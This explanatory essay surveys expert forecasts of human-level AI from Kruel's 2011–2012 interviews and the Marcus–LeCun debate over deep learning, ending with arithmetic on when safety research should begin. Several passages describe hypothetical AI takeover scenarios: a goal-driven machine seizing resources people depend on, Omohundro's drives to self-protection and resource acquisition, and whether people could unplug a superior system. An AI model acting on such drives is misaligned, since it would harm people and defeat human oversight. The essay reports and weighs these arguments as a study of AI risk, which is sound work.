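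Several recipients objected to the phrase "human-level intelligence" because machines were already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Kruel changed the phrase to AI "roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming". He later added "or better, perhaps unevenly", so that nobody had to imagine a machine that matched people exactly. He also replaced the question about provable friendliness with one about the importance of researching the risks. Kevin Korb, who had taught machine learning at Monash University, pointed out that humanity is certain to die out eventually, so Kruel added "within 100 years" to the extinction question.

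### Shane Legg

Shane Legg had worked on mathematical models of superintelligent machines and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In 2011 he told Kruel that he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

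In a post of 31 December 2011, Legg restated his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. He gave it a mean of 2028 and a mode, or likeliest year, of 2025. Counted from 2011, these are 17 and 14 years away. In a log-normal distribution

mean / mode = e^(3σ²/2),

where σ measures the spread, so σ is about 0.36. The 10%, 50% and 90% dates then come out at roughly 2021, 2027 and 2036. The middle date agrees with the one he gave Kruel, but the tail does not. His answer to Kruel left a one-in-ten chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2050, and the curve leaves only about 1%. In the same post he predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple problems that were new to it.

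Legg wanted much more money for work on AI risk, but he thought the main obstacle was cultural. He expected the subject to stay on the fringe until people took seriously the idea of AGI within their lifetimes. He also worried that once they did, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

Despite all this, Legg doubted that much safety work was possible yet. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, let alone on how a human-level machine would work, so he could not see how they would make one safe. He agreed that some theoretical questions were worth studying, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. A reader replied that people could check a range of possible designs for safety before building any of them. That would require knowing which designs matter, which Legg thought nobody knew in 2011.

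Kruel also asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was less than five years away. Legg suggested a machine that could learn a wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's 2013 Atari system learned a small set of games from raw perception, but it did not attempt transfer, since the team trained a separate network for every game.

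### Nils Nilsson

Nils Nilsson of Stanford University, who had worked on AI since the field's early years, replaced "human-level" with the ability to do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. His dates for this were 2030, 2050 and 2100. He gave such a machine a 5% chance of becoming superhuman within hours of first existing, 50% within days and 90% within five years. Yet he put the chance of badly done AI causing human extinction during the century at 0.01%. He still wanted safety work to begin at once with a "little more" money, and to grow as AGI came closer.

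LessWrong readers found these answers hard to reconcile. Taken together, Nilsson's dates and his 90% imply a chance of about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% that superhuman machines will exist by around 2100. If the chance of extinction is one in 10,000, then even after such machines arrive it can be no more than about

0.0001 / 0.81 ≈ 1 in 8,000.

If Nilsson assumed that someone would build badly done AI, as the question required, the figure is about 1 in 9,000. The answers are consistent, but they require great confidence that superhuman machines would not wipe people out.

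His definition explains some of that confidence. Nilsson said he was using his employment test for superhuman intelligence too, so by 90% he may only have meant that a machine able to do 80% of jobs would soon do nearly all of them, and do them better. Such machines could transform the economy without having any aims of their own. He may also have assumed that the safety work he recommended would succeed, in which case the 0.01% is no reason to skip it. He was asked only about extinction, so he could have thought a lesser disaster much more likely. He described his answers as "maybe hasty", and he could have written 0.01% just to mean "very small".

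The 0.01% chance of extinction is easier to reconcile with his wish to start work. In a world of seven billion people, it amounts to an expected loss of 700,000 lives, which would justify a little more money.

### Would a human-level machine quickly improve itself?

Some respondents who saw little danger still thought a sufficiently capable machine would improve quickly. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona was "quite sure" that a machine able to understand what it read would become vastly more productive than people within days, weeks or months. But he thought building one was well beyond anyone's ability, and he put the risk of extinction near zero. Hector Levesque, a Canadian specialist in knowledge representation, said he had "no idea" when human-level AI would come. He thought there was a good chance of rapid improvement afterwards, because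 such a machine should learn what people know more quickly than people do.

William Uther, another respondent in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, asked whether a laboratory of 50 researchers has above-human intelligence and, if so, why laboratories had not set off a runaway increase in intelligence by designing ever better laboratories. An anonymous respondent likewise noted that many humans had worked on AI for a long time without producing a single human-level AI.

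J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on giving machines a conscience, gave the best reply to this argument. He suggested making 20,000 copies of the first human-level program and organising them like Google or Apple. Unlike a good human researcher, a program can be copied and run on a faster computer. But Hall also thought that much scientific work is limited by experiments and data rather than intelligence, and the copies would still have to wait for those.

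Eray Ozkural, a computer scientist who was trying to build a general AI system, gave a mathematical reason for doubt. There are 2ⁿ possible programs of n bits, so a machine that searches through all of them needs twice as much computing power for each extra bit. A thousandfold increase in speed is about ten doublings, so it would extend the search by only about ten bits. Ozkural cautioned against giving this argument too much weight, since the complexity of the solutions a machine can find may not be the right measure of its intelligence. The limit also wouldn't apply to a machine that found a better way to search.

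### Whether a machine needs bad intentions to be dangerous

Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, put the probability of extinction at "Zero" and called the idea ludicrous. He compared a superintelligent machine to an unworldly boffin who thinks about whatever people ask him to and has no wish to change the world. As far as he knew, nobody was building machines with a lust for power. Hayes also denied that learning makes a machine more intelligent, because the machine ends up knowing more but still learns in the same way.

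Peter Bentley of University College London agreed with Hayes and found the discussion "a little silly". He wished AI were on course to build something as clever as a frog. He thought clever AI was harmless and worried only about AI so stupid that it "kills us by accident". He reasoned that humans are the ultimate killers, so any intelligent machine would stay on good terms with them.

Monica Anderson, who had founded a company to pursue human-like AI, had a different reason for confidence. She gave an early 50% date, 2026, and put the risk of extinction at 0.00%. She argued that the world is too unpredictable for any intelligence to avoid mistakes, so ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best AI could always unplug the newest one. Her argument assumes that the older copies remain loyal and that the gap between them and the new machine is small, so it fails if AI improves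 as fast as Nilsson expected.

Ozkural showed how a machine with no ill will could still be dangerous. Hayes's boffin is safe because it has no goals, but Ozkural imagined an artificial scientist whose only goal is to learn as much as possible about the world. This requires ever more computing power and materials, so the machine keeps expanding and eventually takes resources that people depend on. Ozkural therefore advised against building machines that act on their own, and thought that a program which only answers scientific questions would need little work on friendliness.

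Laurent Orseau, who worked on AGI, agreed that a program that only answers questions would be the safest kind. But he thought a system that can't act or ask questions can't learn on its own and may never become as intelligent as its makers would like. They would then have a reason to give it more freedom.

Uther's worry was similar to Ozkural's. He expected problems like those of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods, rather than those in the film *The Terminator*. He found the apprentice's kind less worrying because the machine would not be trying to hurt anyone, and he thought an off switch would solve most *Terminator*-style problems. He still thought safety was worth a small number of researchers studying. Readers objected that he had underestimated how badly an obedient machine could go wrong.

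### Objections to "provably friendly"

Nearly everyone who discussed the idea of provably friendly AI rejected it. Pei Wang, who was building a general-purpose AI system, asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had needed to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. He thought people would have to educate a learning machine to be friendly, as they do children, because its behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design. Hall compared demanding such a proof to demanding proof from a baby's DNA that the baby would never sin.

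These are good objections to proof, but they don't apply to other kinds of safety work. Hall himself wanted AI systems to go through standard testing and quality assurance. Wang thought it important to be aware of the danger but didn't consider it a reason to stop. When Kruel reworded his question to ask about research on the risks instead of proof, Korb, whose 50% date was 2200, called this "the key issue in the ethics of AI". He wrote that the work might have to cease if there was no good case that it was safe.

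Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks who led a research group in Switzerland, was more fatalistic. In XiXiDu's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, posted on 15 June 2011, he predicted that once someone published a practical recipe for self-improving AI, users would give their machines many different goals, some of which would conflict with human ones. He expected competition to determine which goals survived. One reader was shocked that he did not conclude that nobody should publish the recipe.

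### Why some expected it soon and others did not

Schmidhuber thought rapid self-improvement likely within the next few decades because his own group's work seemed "almost there". He had designed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help it reach its goal. He proposed to start it with an algorithm by Marcus Hutter. If the fastest method that provably solves a well-defined problem takes t(x) steps on input x, Hutter's takes at most about

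(1 + ε) · t(x) + c,

where ε is as small as one likes and c does not depend on x. In theory this is almost as good as knowing the best method in advance. But c includes the cost of searching through possible proofs, and the number of candidates is astronomical, since there are 2^1,000,000 strings of just a million bits. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the constant still mattered for real problems, but he hoped that researchers would soon scale the method down to practical machines.

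Leo Pape, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's own group, expected human-level AI to take at least several hundred years. He thought it would need a body and that making better machines would take "long and hard work". He suggested that Kruel ask some roboticists. One roboticist who replied, Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories, gave the years 2032, 2052 and 2072 but called his answers wild guesses.

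Others judged the risk by the field's record. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina wrote that human-level AI always takes longer than people think. He had long wondered about Kruel's questions and was surprised that others were not more concerned, but he was not worried at present because the problems of AI seemed so difficult. He also expected people to take precautions. He wanted robots to have an ethical system and noted that their makers would need to understand the robots well enough to be sure they could not bypass it.

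Donald Loveland, a retired specialist in automated theorem proving, thought machines would probably need more than 100 years to replace people fully. He put the eventual chance of human extinction at 95%, far above Nilsson's 0.01%, yet he too thought people were safe from an AI takeover this century. That 95% included the possibility that humans would slowly evolve into artificial life, and he hoped the human race would last long enough for that.

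Daniel Burfoot, who answered in the comments on *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, was unusual in showing how he reached his dates. He guessed that human-level AI needed three to seven more discoveries as important as information theory, and that one came every 25 years. He concluded that it would arrive between 2050 and 2150. But three to seven such intervals are 75 to 175 years, so counting from 2011 gives 2086 to 2186. Another reader asked why the rate should stay constant when the number of researchers was growing exponentially. Hanson's estimate was in centuries and the pollsters' in decades because they also made different assumptions about acceleration.

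The table sorts twenty of Kruel's respondents by how soon they expected human-level AI and whether they wanted safety work. "Soon" means the respondent gave a year before 2040 as the date by which human-level AI was 50% likely or, in Schmidhuber's case, said "the next few decades". Respondents who gave no date appear with the sceptics because they thought human-level AI was distant, poorly defined or behind schedule.

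| Position | Respondent | 10% / 50% / 90% dates | Danger of extinction | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon, wanted safety work | Legg | 2018 / 2028 / 2050 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Much more money |
| | Orseau | 2017 / 2032 / 2100 | Low if people take it seriously | Quite important |
| | Richard Loosemore (AGI researcher) | 2015 / 2020 / 2025 | Rejected the question | Essential, but not difficult |
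| Soon, did not | Anderson | 2020 / 2026 / 2034 | 0.00% | Not very important |
| | Hall | 2020 / 2030 / 2040 | Unlikely | Ordinary testing |
| | Wang | 2020 / 2030 / 2050 | Possible, no number | Educate the machine |
| | Ozkural | 2025 / 2030 / 2045 | High for machines with selfish goals | Avoid building such machines |
| | Schmidhuber | Next few decades | "Low for the next few months" | Attempts at proof doomed |
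| Later, wanted safety work | Nilsson | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.01% this century | Start now, then expand |
| | Korb | 2050 / 2200 / 2500 | No number | The key ethical issue |
| | Loveland | none / after 2112 / 2212 | 95% eventually | Important to try |
| | Plaisted | None | Other disasters likelier | Yes |
| | Uther | None | Deliberate destruction very unlikely | A few researchers |
| | Levesque | None | Low | As for any technology |
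| Later, did not | Rohrer | 2032 / 2052 / 2072 | Under 1% | No more money |
| | Tim Finin (University of Maryland) | 2032 / 2112 / 2212 | 0.001 | No |
| | Pape | Several hundred years | "not impossible" | Proof impossible |
| | Cohen | None | Near zero | Solve general intelligence first |
| | Bentley | None | Extremely unlikely | No |
| | Hayes | None | Zero | No |

Three of the eight who expected AGI soon wanted safety work, as did six of the other twelve, though Levesque only in the mildest sense. A person's predicted dates did not indicate whether they were concerned. Legg and Korb both thought the danger deserved serious attention, although their 50% dates were 172 years apart. Anderson disagreed with Legg completely about the danger, even though their 50% dates were only two years apart.

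The dates depended heavily on what a person worked on. Eleven people in the table gave all three dates. Kruel introduced seven of them as working on or writing about general AI, and their 50% dates range from 2020 to 2032. The other four gave 2050, 2052, 2112 and 2200. The gap between the two groups is far wider than the eight to ten years in the Müller–Bostrom poll.

In the comments on *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, wrote that he suspected AGI researchers considered only the techniques they already knew, which would either work within a few decades or fail. He thought this led them to give too much weight to early dates and too little to late ones. Another commenter replied that the more people read of the AGI literature, the sooner they expected AGI, even when they hoped it was far off. Both explanations fit the dates in the table.

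### Who answered, and when

Kruel had no fixed list of people to ask, so there is no response rate to compare with the 31% in the Müller–Bostrom poll. He wrote in June 2011 that most of the experts he had contacted had not responded. Among those who replied but declined, one had an employer that did not allow such interviews, and another would not state a firm opinion publicly but might be "more forthcoming" in a bar. The published answers are therefore what people were willing to tell strangers under their own names, and they may have been more or less worried in private.

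Some people also had an interest in calming the public. The interview with John Laird and Kristinn Thórisson appeared only on Kruel's website. Thórisson's institute in Iceland, IIIM, advertised it in *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI* as having helped to dispel "concerns and misconceptions about AI".

The wording of the questions put some people off. Paul Christiano, later a well-known safety researcher, warned Kruel that his questions might make researchers less receptive to serious arguments about risk. Shulman feared that unsolicited emails from laymen might do the same, particularly with Bostrom's academic book on the subject on its way. Alan Bundy, a professor of AI, did not answer the questions directly and said that such questions made him want to challenge their hidden assumptions. Someone on the LessWrong page for the series called it "unreflective, poorly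 thought-out". XiXiDu replied in *Interview Series On Risks From AI* that he had twice asked the community to improve the questions and had changed them both times.

Kruel got more numbers with the new wording, but this is weak evidence that the wording was better. He published replies from 22 people in four group interviews. Seven of the eleven who answered the new question about dates gave all three dates, compared with three of the ten who answered the old one. But six of those seven were working on or writing about general AI, and may have had dates ready however he phrased the question.

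All four group interviews had appeared by 19 January 2012, months before the Toronto team won the ImageNet contest, so the series does not record how the twenty people in the table reacted to the success of deep learning. A few interviews came later. The edit history of *Interview series on risks from AI*, the page that lists them all, shows that Kruel's interviews with Matt Mahoney and the mathematician Timothy Gowers were added after a link to a MIRI article from 2013.

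A few of the researchers commented on neural networks. One anonymous expert thought that no current technique would lead to human-like intelligence without a breakthrough from someone like Newton or Einstein. Loveland expected the first superhuman intelligence to be a simulation of the human mind built from "advanced neural-net-like structures". Nilsson, known for his work on search, planning and knowledge representation, told Kruel that Andrew Ng, Geoffrey Hinton and the inventor Jeff Hawkins were "on the right track" with their deep networks modelled on the brain.

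## What researchers argued in public about deep learning

Nearly all of Kruel's respondents wrote before deep learning was in the news. The public argument began in late November 2012, when the New York Times reported the new results on its front page. Two professors at New York University, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, did much of the arguing. Marcus, a psychologist who studied how small children learn language, thought deep learning lacked most of what intelligence needs. LeCun, who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s and took charge of Facebook's new AI laboratory in December 2013, believed in the method but often attacked the claims people made for it.

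### The reports in the New York Times

In *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, the reporter John Markoff (2012) described successes well beyond ImageNet. Geoffrey Hinton's students had won a contest to predict which molecules might make good drugs. They entered at the last minute, knew nothing specific about how the molecules bind to their targets, and had little data for a neural network. A Swiss program misread 0.54% of a set of traffic-sign pictures, while 32 people misread 1.16% on average. Microsoft's chief scientist gave a lecture in China while a computer translated his words into Mandarin and spoke them in an imitation of his voice, although its speech recognition still got one word in seven or eight wrong.

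Hinton made the boldest claim in the article, that the approach "scales beautifully" and researchers only had to "keep making it bigger and faster, and it will get better". LeCun spoke of "stunning new results". Markoff reminded readers that some computer scientists in the 1960s had thought a workable AI was ten years away, and that a wave of AI companies had collapsed in the 1980s.

In December 2013, Markoff announced in *Brainlike Computers, Learning From Experience* that computers had "entered the age when they are able to learn from their own mistakes". The article was mostly about neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons. Markoff also mentioned that more than 760 students had enrolled in Andrew Ng's machine-learning course at Stanford that autumn.

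Marcus (2014) replied within days in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again*. He opened by saying that, according to the Times, true AI was "just around the corner". This was unfair, since Markoff had written that a thinking computer was "still far off on the digital horizon" and had quoted a chip designer, Kwabena Boahen, who said of theories about how brains work, "We have no clue." Marcus had a better case when he complained that little of this was new. Machines had been learning from their mistakes since the perceptron, a simple neural network of 1957, which the Times had also greeted as a revolution.

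### What deep learning could not do

Marcus had made his main technical argument a year earlier, in answer to Markoff's first report. In *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (Marcus, 2012), he called deep learning "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines" and named four things it lacked.

Marcus argued that deep learning lacked a way to represent causes. A network can learn from medical records that measles and a rash occur together, but the correlation is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show that measles causes the rash. He argued that deep learning also lacked abstract ideas such as "sibling" or "identical to". Siblings need not look alike, so no pattern of visual features picks them out, and "identical to" applies equally well to objects nobody has seen before. Deep learning also had no obvious way to draw logical conclusions,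 and it was a long way from using general knowledge about what objects are and what people use them for. Marcus pointed to Watson, the IBM system that had beaten people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which combined techniques like deep learning with statistical inference and deductive reasoning.

In *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again*, Marcus tested what he considered the best publicly available program that applied deep learning to language, a Stanford system that judged whether a film review was favourable. He gave it a sentence with a list of a film's many faults, followed by the claim that the film sends the audience out "on a cloud of rapture". The program rated this very negative. When his collaborator Ernest Davis tried it, the program rated "This is not a book to be ignored" negative and "No one interested in the subject can afford to ignore this book" neutral.

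The program plainly did not understand these sentences. But a handful of sentences is a very small test, and its makers had built the program only to sort reviews. Its failures show how poor the technology was at the beginning of 2014. They are much weaker evidence about Hinton's claim, which concerned what a larger network with different training might do.

LeCun agreed with much of the diagnosis. In *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (Piatetsky, 2014), he said that many of the recent practical successes used purely supervised learning, in which people label every example. He said these networks differed little from those of the late 1980s except in their size, the amount of data and a few new tricks. In February 2015 he told IEEE Spectrum that animals and people learn differently. Babies find out for themselves that the world is three-dimensional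 and that an object still exists when another one hides it.

LeCun thought the missing part was unsupervised learning, which finds structure in data without labels. In a public question session in May 2014, excerpted in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he said everyone agreed that this was the future but few of his colleagues thought they had a good solution. His group had improved a pedestrian detector by first training it without labels, but this approach worked mainly where labelled data were scarce. He acknowledged to IEEE Spectrum that in other cases, collecting more labelled data could beat the unsupervised methods. He also listed combining deep learning with reasoning as a big challenge for the next several years.

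Marcus and LeCun agreed that the networks of 2014 lacked common sense, but disagreed about how machines would acquire it. In PBS's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from around the time of the film *Her*, Marcus said that common-sense reasoning needs "a lot of very carefully developed information" and that researchers should study how people make complicated inferences. LeCun expected networks to learn nearly everything. He told his Reddit audience that researchers' methods rely more on learning as they get more data, and that this would happen with language as it had with speech and handwriting.

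Researchers also disagreed about early attempts at reasoning. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015) describes a "memory network" from LeCun's laboratory, a neural network with a separate store for facts. The laboratory trained it on questions about simple stories in which characters move between rooms. It could then answer "Where was Frodo before Mount Doom?" from a very simplified plot of *The Lord of the Rings*, although many of the names were not in its training stories. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied that conversation needs logic and planning, which are very different from sorting images or sounds. Marcus thought language might be one of the domains where people "just never had enough" data.

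A similar exchange concerned video games. Marcus (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, an article for the Wall Street Journal, cited a teenager's ability to learn a new video game as something computers could not match. Electronic Design's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (2014) responded with the example of DeepMind's Atari program, which had learned several. Marcus (2016), in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, replied that Atari was an unusually easy world to learn in, because the program could easily play any number of games and had at most 18 choices at any moment (nine joystick positions, with or without the fire button). A household robot has vastly more choices and must never make certain mistakes, such as putting the cat in the dishwasher.

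This was a fair point about robots, but Marcus's term for the program's method, "brute force", understates what it did. With eighteen choices per move, there are 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, possible sequences of ten moves. The program did not have to try them all, because its estimates of which moves were promising carried over to new screens.

### Which gaps have closed

In 2016, Marcus doubted that deep learning would master language because nobody could collect enough sentences paired with their meanings. Transcribed speech was easy to collect, he said, but a linguist had to write down the meaning of each sentence. He was right that such pairs are hard to produce, but researchers later stopped needing them. A network can be trained to predict the next word of an ordinary text, and the text itself supplies the correct answer.

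Researchers now call this self-supervised learning. LeCun had recommended it for years, but in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he had expected the breakthrough to come from video and was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. He explains the difference by the number of possible answers. A language has a finite number of words, so a network can give a probability for each. It can't do this for video frames, because even a grey frame of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

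By the end of 2026 most of the gaps on Marcus's list have closed, at least where the problem can be put in words. Large language models, the networks trained in this way, can explain how a disease produces its symptoms, work out which people are siblings and say what a corkscrew is for. AI systems also prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so they evidently have some way to perform logical inference.

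LeCun thinks AI systems still lack causal knowledge of the physical world. He wants what he calls a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the state that will follow. A machine with such a model could simulate actions and choose a sequence that reaches its goal. He says current systems don't come close to animals in understanding the physical world or in planning. His claim about planning is now hard to defend in general, since AI agents complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, but it is easier to defend for physical tasks.

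Whether deep learning alone closed the gaps depends partly on what counts as deep learning. LeCun and Manyika discuss systems in which a language model writes many possible answers and a second neural network rates them and picks the best. If the answer is a program or a mathematical proof, another program can run or check it, and training can reward the model for correct results. LeCun says that language models that search this way are no longer "pure" language models, and points out that the basic idea of generating options and pruning them dates from the 1960s.

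Someone who sides with Marcus can therefore say that the reasoning came from combining deep learning with other methods, much as in Watson. But the network that writes the answers and the one that rates them both learned from data, and nobody wrote down rules for what a sibling is. The search and the checking are old techniques that achieved little in language until good networks could guide them. On this evidence, deep learning contributed most to the reasoning, though Marcus claimed in 2012 only that it was part of what was needed. He and LeCun have since quarrelled about who deserves credit for pointing out the limits of language models, as Marcus's *The false glorification of Yann LeCun* shows.

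### Why a believer in neural networks attacked the hype

In October 2013 the start-up Vicarious announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out, with a success rate of up to 90%. LeCun responded with an angry Google+ post, preserved in the mailing-list thread *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA ‘Turing test’*. He called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind". He wrote that anyone can claim success on a data set they assembled themselves, and that journalists should ignore such claims unless the company has excellent results on a widely accepted test such as ImageNet. He told them to be even more suspicious if the company says its software works on the principles of the human brain.

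Dileep George, of Vicarious, replied that the 90% figure came from 10,000 CAPTCHAs downloaded from a real service, and he linked to them so that others could check. His reply dealt with the suspicion that the images were specially made, but it did not include the comparison LeCun had asked for. In May 2014 LeCun still thought Vicarious was "mostly hype".

LeCun was objecting only to the evidence for one company's claim. In the same post he praised the "extremely impressive applications of deep learning" at Google, Baidu and elsewhere. A few months later he advised people on Reddit to keep enlarging their networks until the accuracy stopped improving, which is close to what Hinton had told Markoff. These positions were consistent because an accurate image classifier is far less capable than a general intelligence.

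He also worried that exaggeration harms research. He wrote that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims and could not deliver. It had happened twice to neural networks, in the late 1960s and again in the mid-1990s, when he was working on them himself.

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), found that people commonly exaggerate the hype in AI's best-known early predictions. It also found that after about 1973 few experts discussed anything like human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Later setbacks must then have followed from narrower promises, such as those of the companies that collapsed in the 1980s. Hype was also not the only reason neural networks lost favour in the 1990s. According to MIT Technology Review, they proved hard to adapt to new problems, and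 a colleague of LeCun's at Bell Labs invented a mathematically neater method that companies soon adopted.

In the second part of his interview (Piatetsky, 2014, *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*), LeCun used this history to warn about deep learning itself. He said researchers with a new technique feel as if they are driving on an open highway, when they are in thick fog in a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He named five earlier waves of AI that had ended in a backlash and said deep learning might be the next, although each of the five had left useful tools behind.

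In *Lessons from Deep Mind Vicarious* (2014), the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that he did not expect another AI winter, because machine learning was already valuable to Google and would be to Facebook. Useful products do give companies a reason to keep funding research, but most researchers had abandoned neural networks even though, by the late 1990s, one of LeCun's systems was reading between 10% and 20% of all the cheques in the United States. The difference in 2014 was that the method was succeeding on many problems at once, and several of the world's richest companies were competing to hire the people who understood it.

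LeCun used a mathematical argument against Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. Progress may look exponential, he told Piatetsky, and still follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs faster and faster before it levels off. A standard sigmoid is

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, m is the time when the curve is halfway there and k sets the speed. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the curve is almost exactly the exponential L · e^(k(t − m)). When progress has reached 5% of the ceiling, the exponential is only about 5% higher than the sigmoid. Nobody could detect so small a difference in anything as hard to measure as progress in AI.

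This is a sound objection to just extending a rising curve, but it doesn't show where the ceiling is, and LeCun himself believed that machines would eventually rival people in intelligence. He added that the singularity requires growth faster than an exponential, reaching infinity at a finite date. That would happen if, for example, the speed of progress rose with the square of the level already reached. But the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described only has to go quickly and far beyond human ability before friction slows it.

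LeCun said that futurists have an incentive to make bold predictions, particularly when they want them to come true. In the IEEE Spectrum interview of February 2015, the journalist Lee Gomes told him that researchers were extremely dismissive of the singularity in private but much milder in public, and asked whether this was because so many powerful people in Silicon Valley believed in it. LeCun answered that researchers have to strike "a delicate balance" with funders, employers and the public, being optimistic without overselling and describing how hard the work is without making it sound hopeless. He disliked hype because it makes that balance harder for honest scientists to strike. Nicholas Carr's blog post *Brains, real and metaphorical* reprints LeCun's complaint that describing deep learning as working "just like the brain" gives it "a bit of the aura of magic".

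He did not quite answer Gomes's question, and by then he was working for Mark Zuckerberg, but his reply is still useful for judging the public record. Researchers may have sounded hopeful because they were thinking of a funder, or cautious because they were thinking of the last AI winter. His own warnings about hype are less suspect, because he wrote the Google+ post before Facebook announced his appointment and said much the same afterwards.

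Researchers who used modest language in public did not necessarily hold modest beliefs. LeCun's post circulated on the mailing list of NuPIC, a rival brain-inspired project, where a contributor who signed himself Jeff urged his colleagues to "under-promise and over-deliver". He then said that there would turn out to be only one way to build intelligent machines, and that it would be based on their approach.

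### Concern without a short timescale

Marcus was sceptical about the speed of progress, but he wanted people to take the dangers of AI seriously. His fullest statement was a New Yorker article of October 2013, *Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Oxford Martin School reprinted. He thought machines would probably be smarter than people at almost everything before the end of the century, and wrote that a hundred years on nobody would care much how long it had taken, "only what happened next". Kurzweil expected human-level AI in less than two decades. Marcus's estimate was "at least double that", mainly because there had been so little progress on common sense. That puts it at around 2050 or later, close to the median answer of the most-cited researchers in the Müller–Bostrom poll.

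James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a book about the dangers of AI, prompted the article. Barrat took his main argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who held that any sufficiently intelligent system with a goal will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. For example, a smart enough chess robot might try to build a spaceship to get more resources for chess.

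Marcus called this presumption "glib". He said that machines that play chess well, such as IBM's Deep Blue, had not shown "the slightest interest in acquiring resources". This is a weak answer to Omohundro, whose claim was about systems smart enough to see how resources would help them. Deep Blue could consider only chess moves and had no means of representing money or electricity, so both sides would expect it not to seek them. Still, the example shows that skill at one task need not bring wider ambitions, and Barrat had argued for such drives without giving an example.

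Marcus, whose argument relied little on Deep Blue, said that a machine's goals might change as it became smarter, and that once computers could reprogram and improve themselves, the risk that they would outwit people in a struggle for resources could not "simply be dismissed". In the PBS interview, he said there was some reason to think that stories of machines getting out of control were fanciful, but no proof, so people should start investing in ways to prevent harm "sooner rather than later". He added that it might take 50 or 100 years to build robots that could do almost anything as well as people.

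Marcus (2013), in *Unknown Unknowns*, argued that people neglect the risks of AI because they underrate distant and unclear dangers. He said they respond to vivid examples, discount the future, dwell on their immediate problems and believe that nature will put itself right. By his informal count, the United States spent more than $2.5 billion a year studying climate change and less than 1% of that, or under $25 million, on the risks of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI together. These biases would lead people to ignore a danger whether or not it was real, so they are not evidence that AI is dangerous.

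Marcus later recalled that his editor at the New Yorker had at first advised him not to write about the threat of AI, because it would sound like science fiction and damage his reputation as a sober scientist. Other researchers may have received similar advice and taken it, in which case the articles published in 2013 understate how many were concerned.

LeCun, like Marcus, expected human-level AI to be a long way off, but he reached the opposite conclusion. He told IEEE Spectrum that some things are worth worrying about today, while others are so far off that people can write science fiction about them but have no reason to worry "just now". The two disagreed about how long the preparations would take and whether anyone could usefully begin them.

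### When safety research would have to start

Some invented numbers, which come from none of these writers, help to show what is at stake. Suppose in 2013 that AGI will certainly arrive in 40 years, and that making it safe takes 30 years of research. The latest date to start is then

2013 + 40 − 30 = 2023.

A long timescale therefore leaves much less spare time than it seems, and anyone who waited until AGI was ten years away would be 20 years late. But this calculation doesn't show that work had to begin in 2013, because the start date depends on how long the research takes. It could wait until 2048 if it needed only five years, but should have started in 2008 if it needed 45.

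Uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for starting research early. Suppose a respondent held the median TOP100 forecast for high-level machine intelligence (10% by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070), and that the probability rises evenly between those dates. If the research took thirty years and began in 2013, there would be a 39% chance that the machines had arrived by the time it finished in 2043. If it began in 2023 and finished in 2053, the chance would be 56%. This respondent could have good reason to want work to begin at once, even with a median estimate 37 years away.

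All of this assumes that early research is worth as much as later research. Shane Legg had already told Kruel that he doubted this, because nobody knew how a human-level machine would work. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute who took the risk from AI seriously, made a more general version of the objection in 2014. He compared looking into the future to being nearsighted. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may later find that another risk mattered more, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. He thought specific research done at the time could quite plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

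If early research is worth a tenth as much as later research, then, other things being equal, it is the better choice only if there is more than a 90% chance that AGI will arrive before anyone can do the later research. Even the most alarmed respondents of the period put the chance far below 90%.

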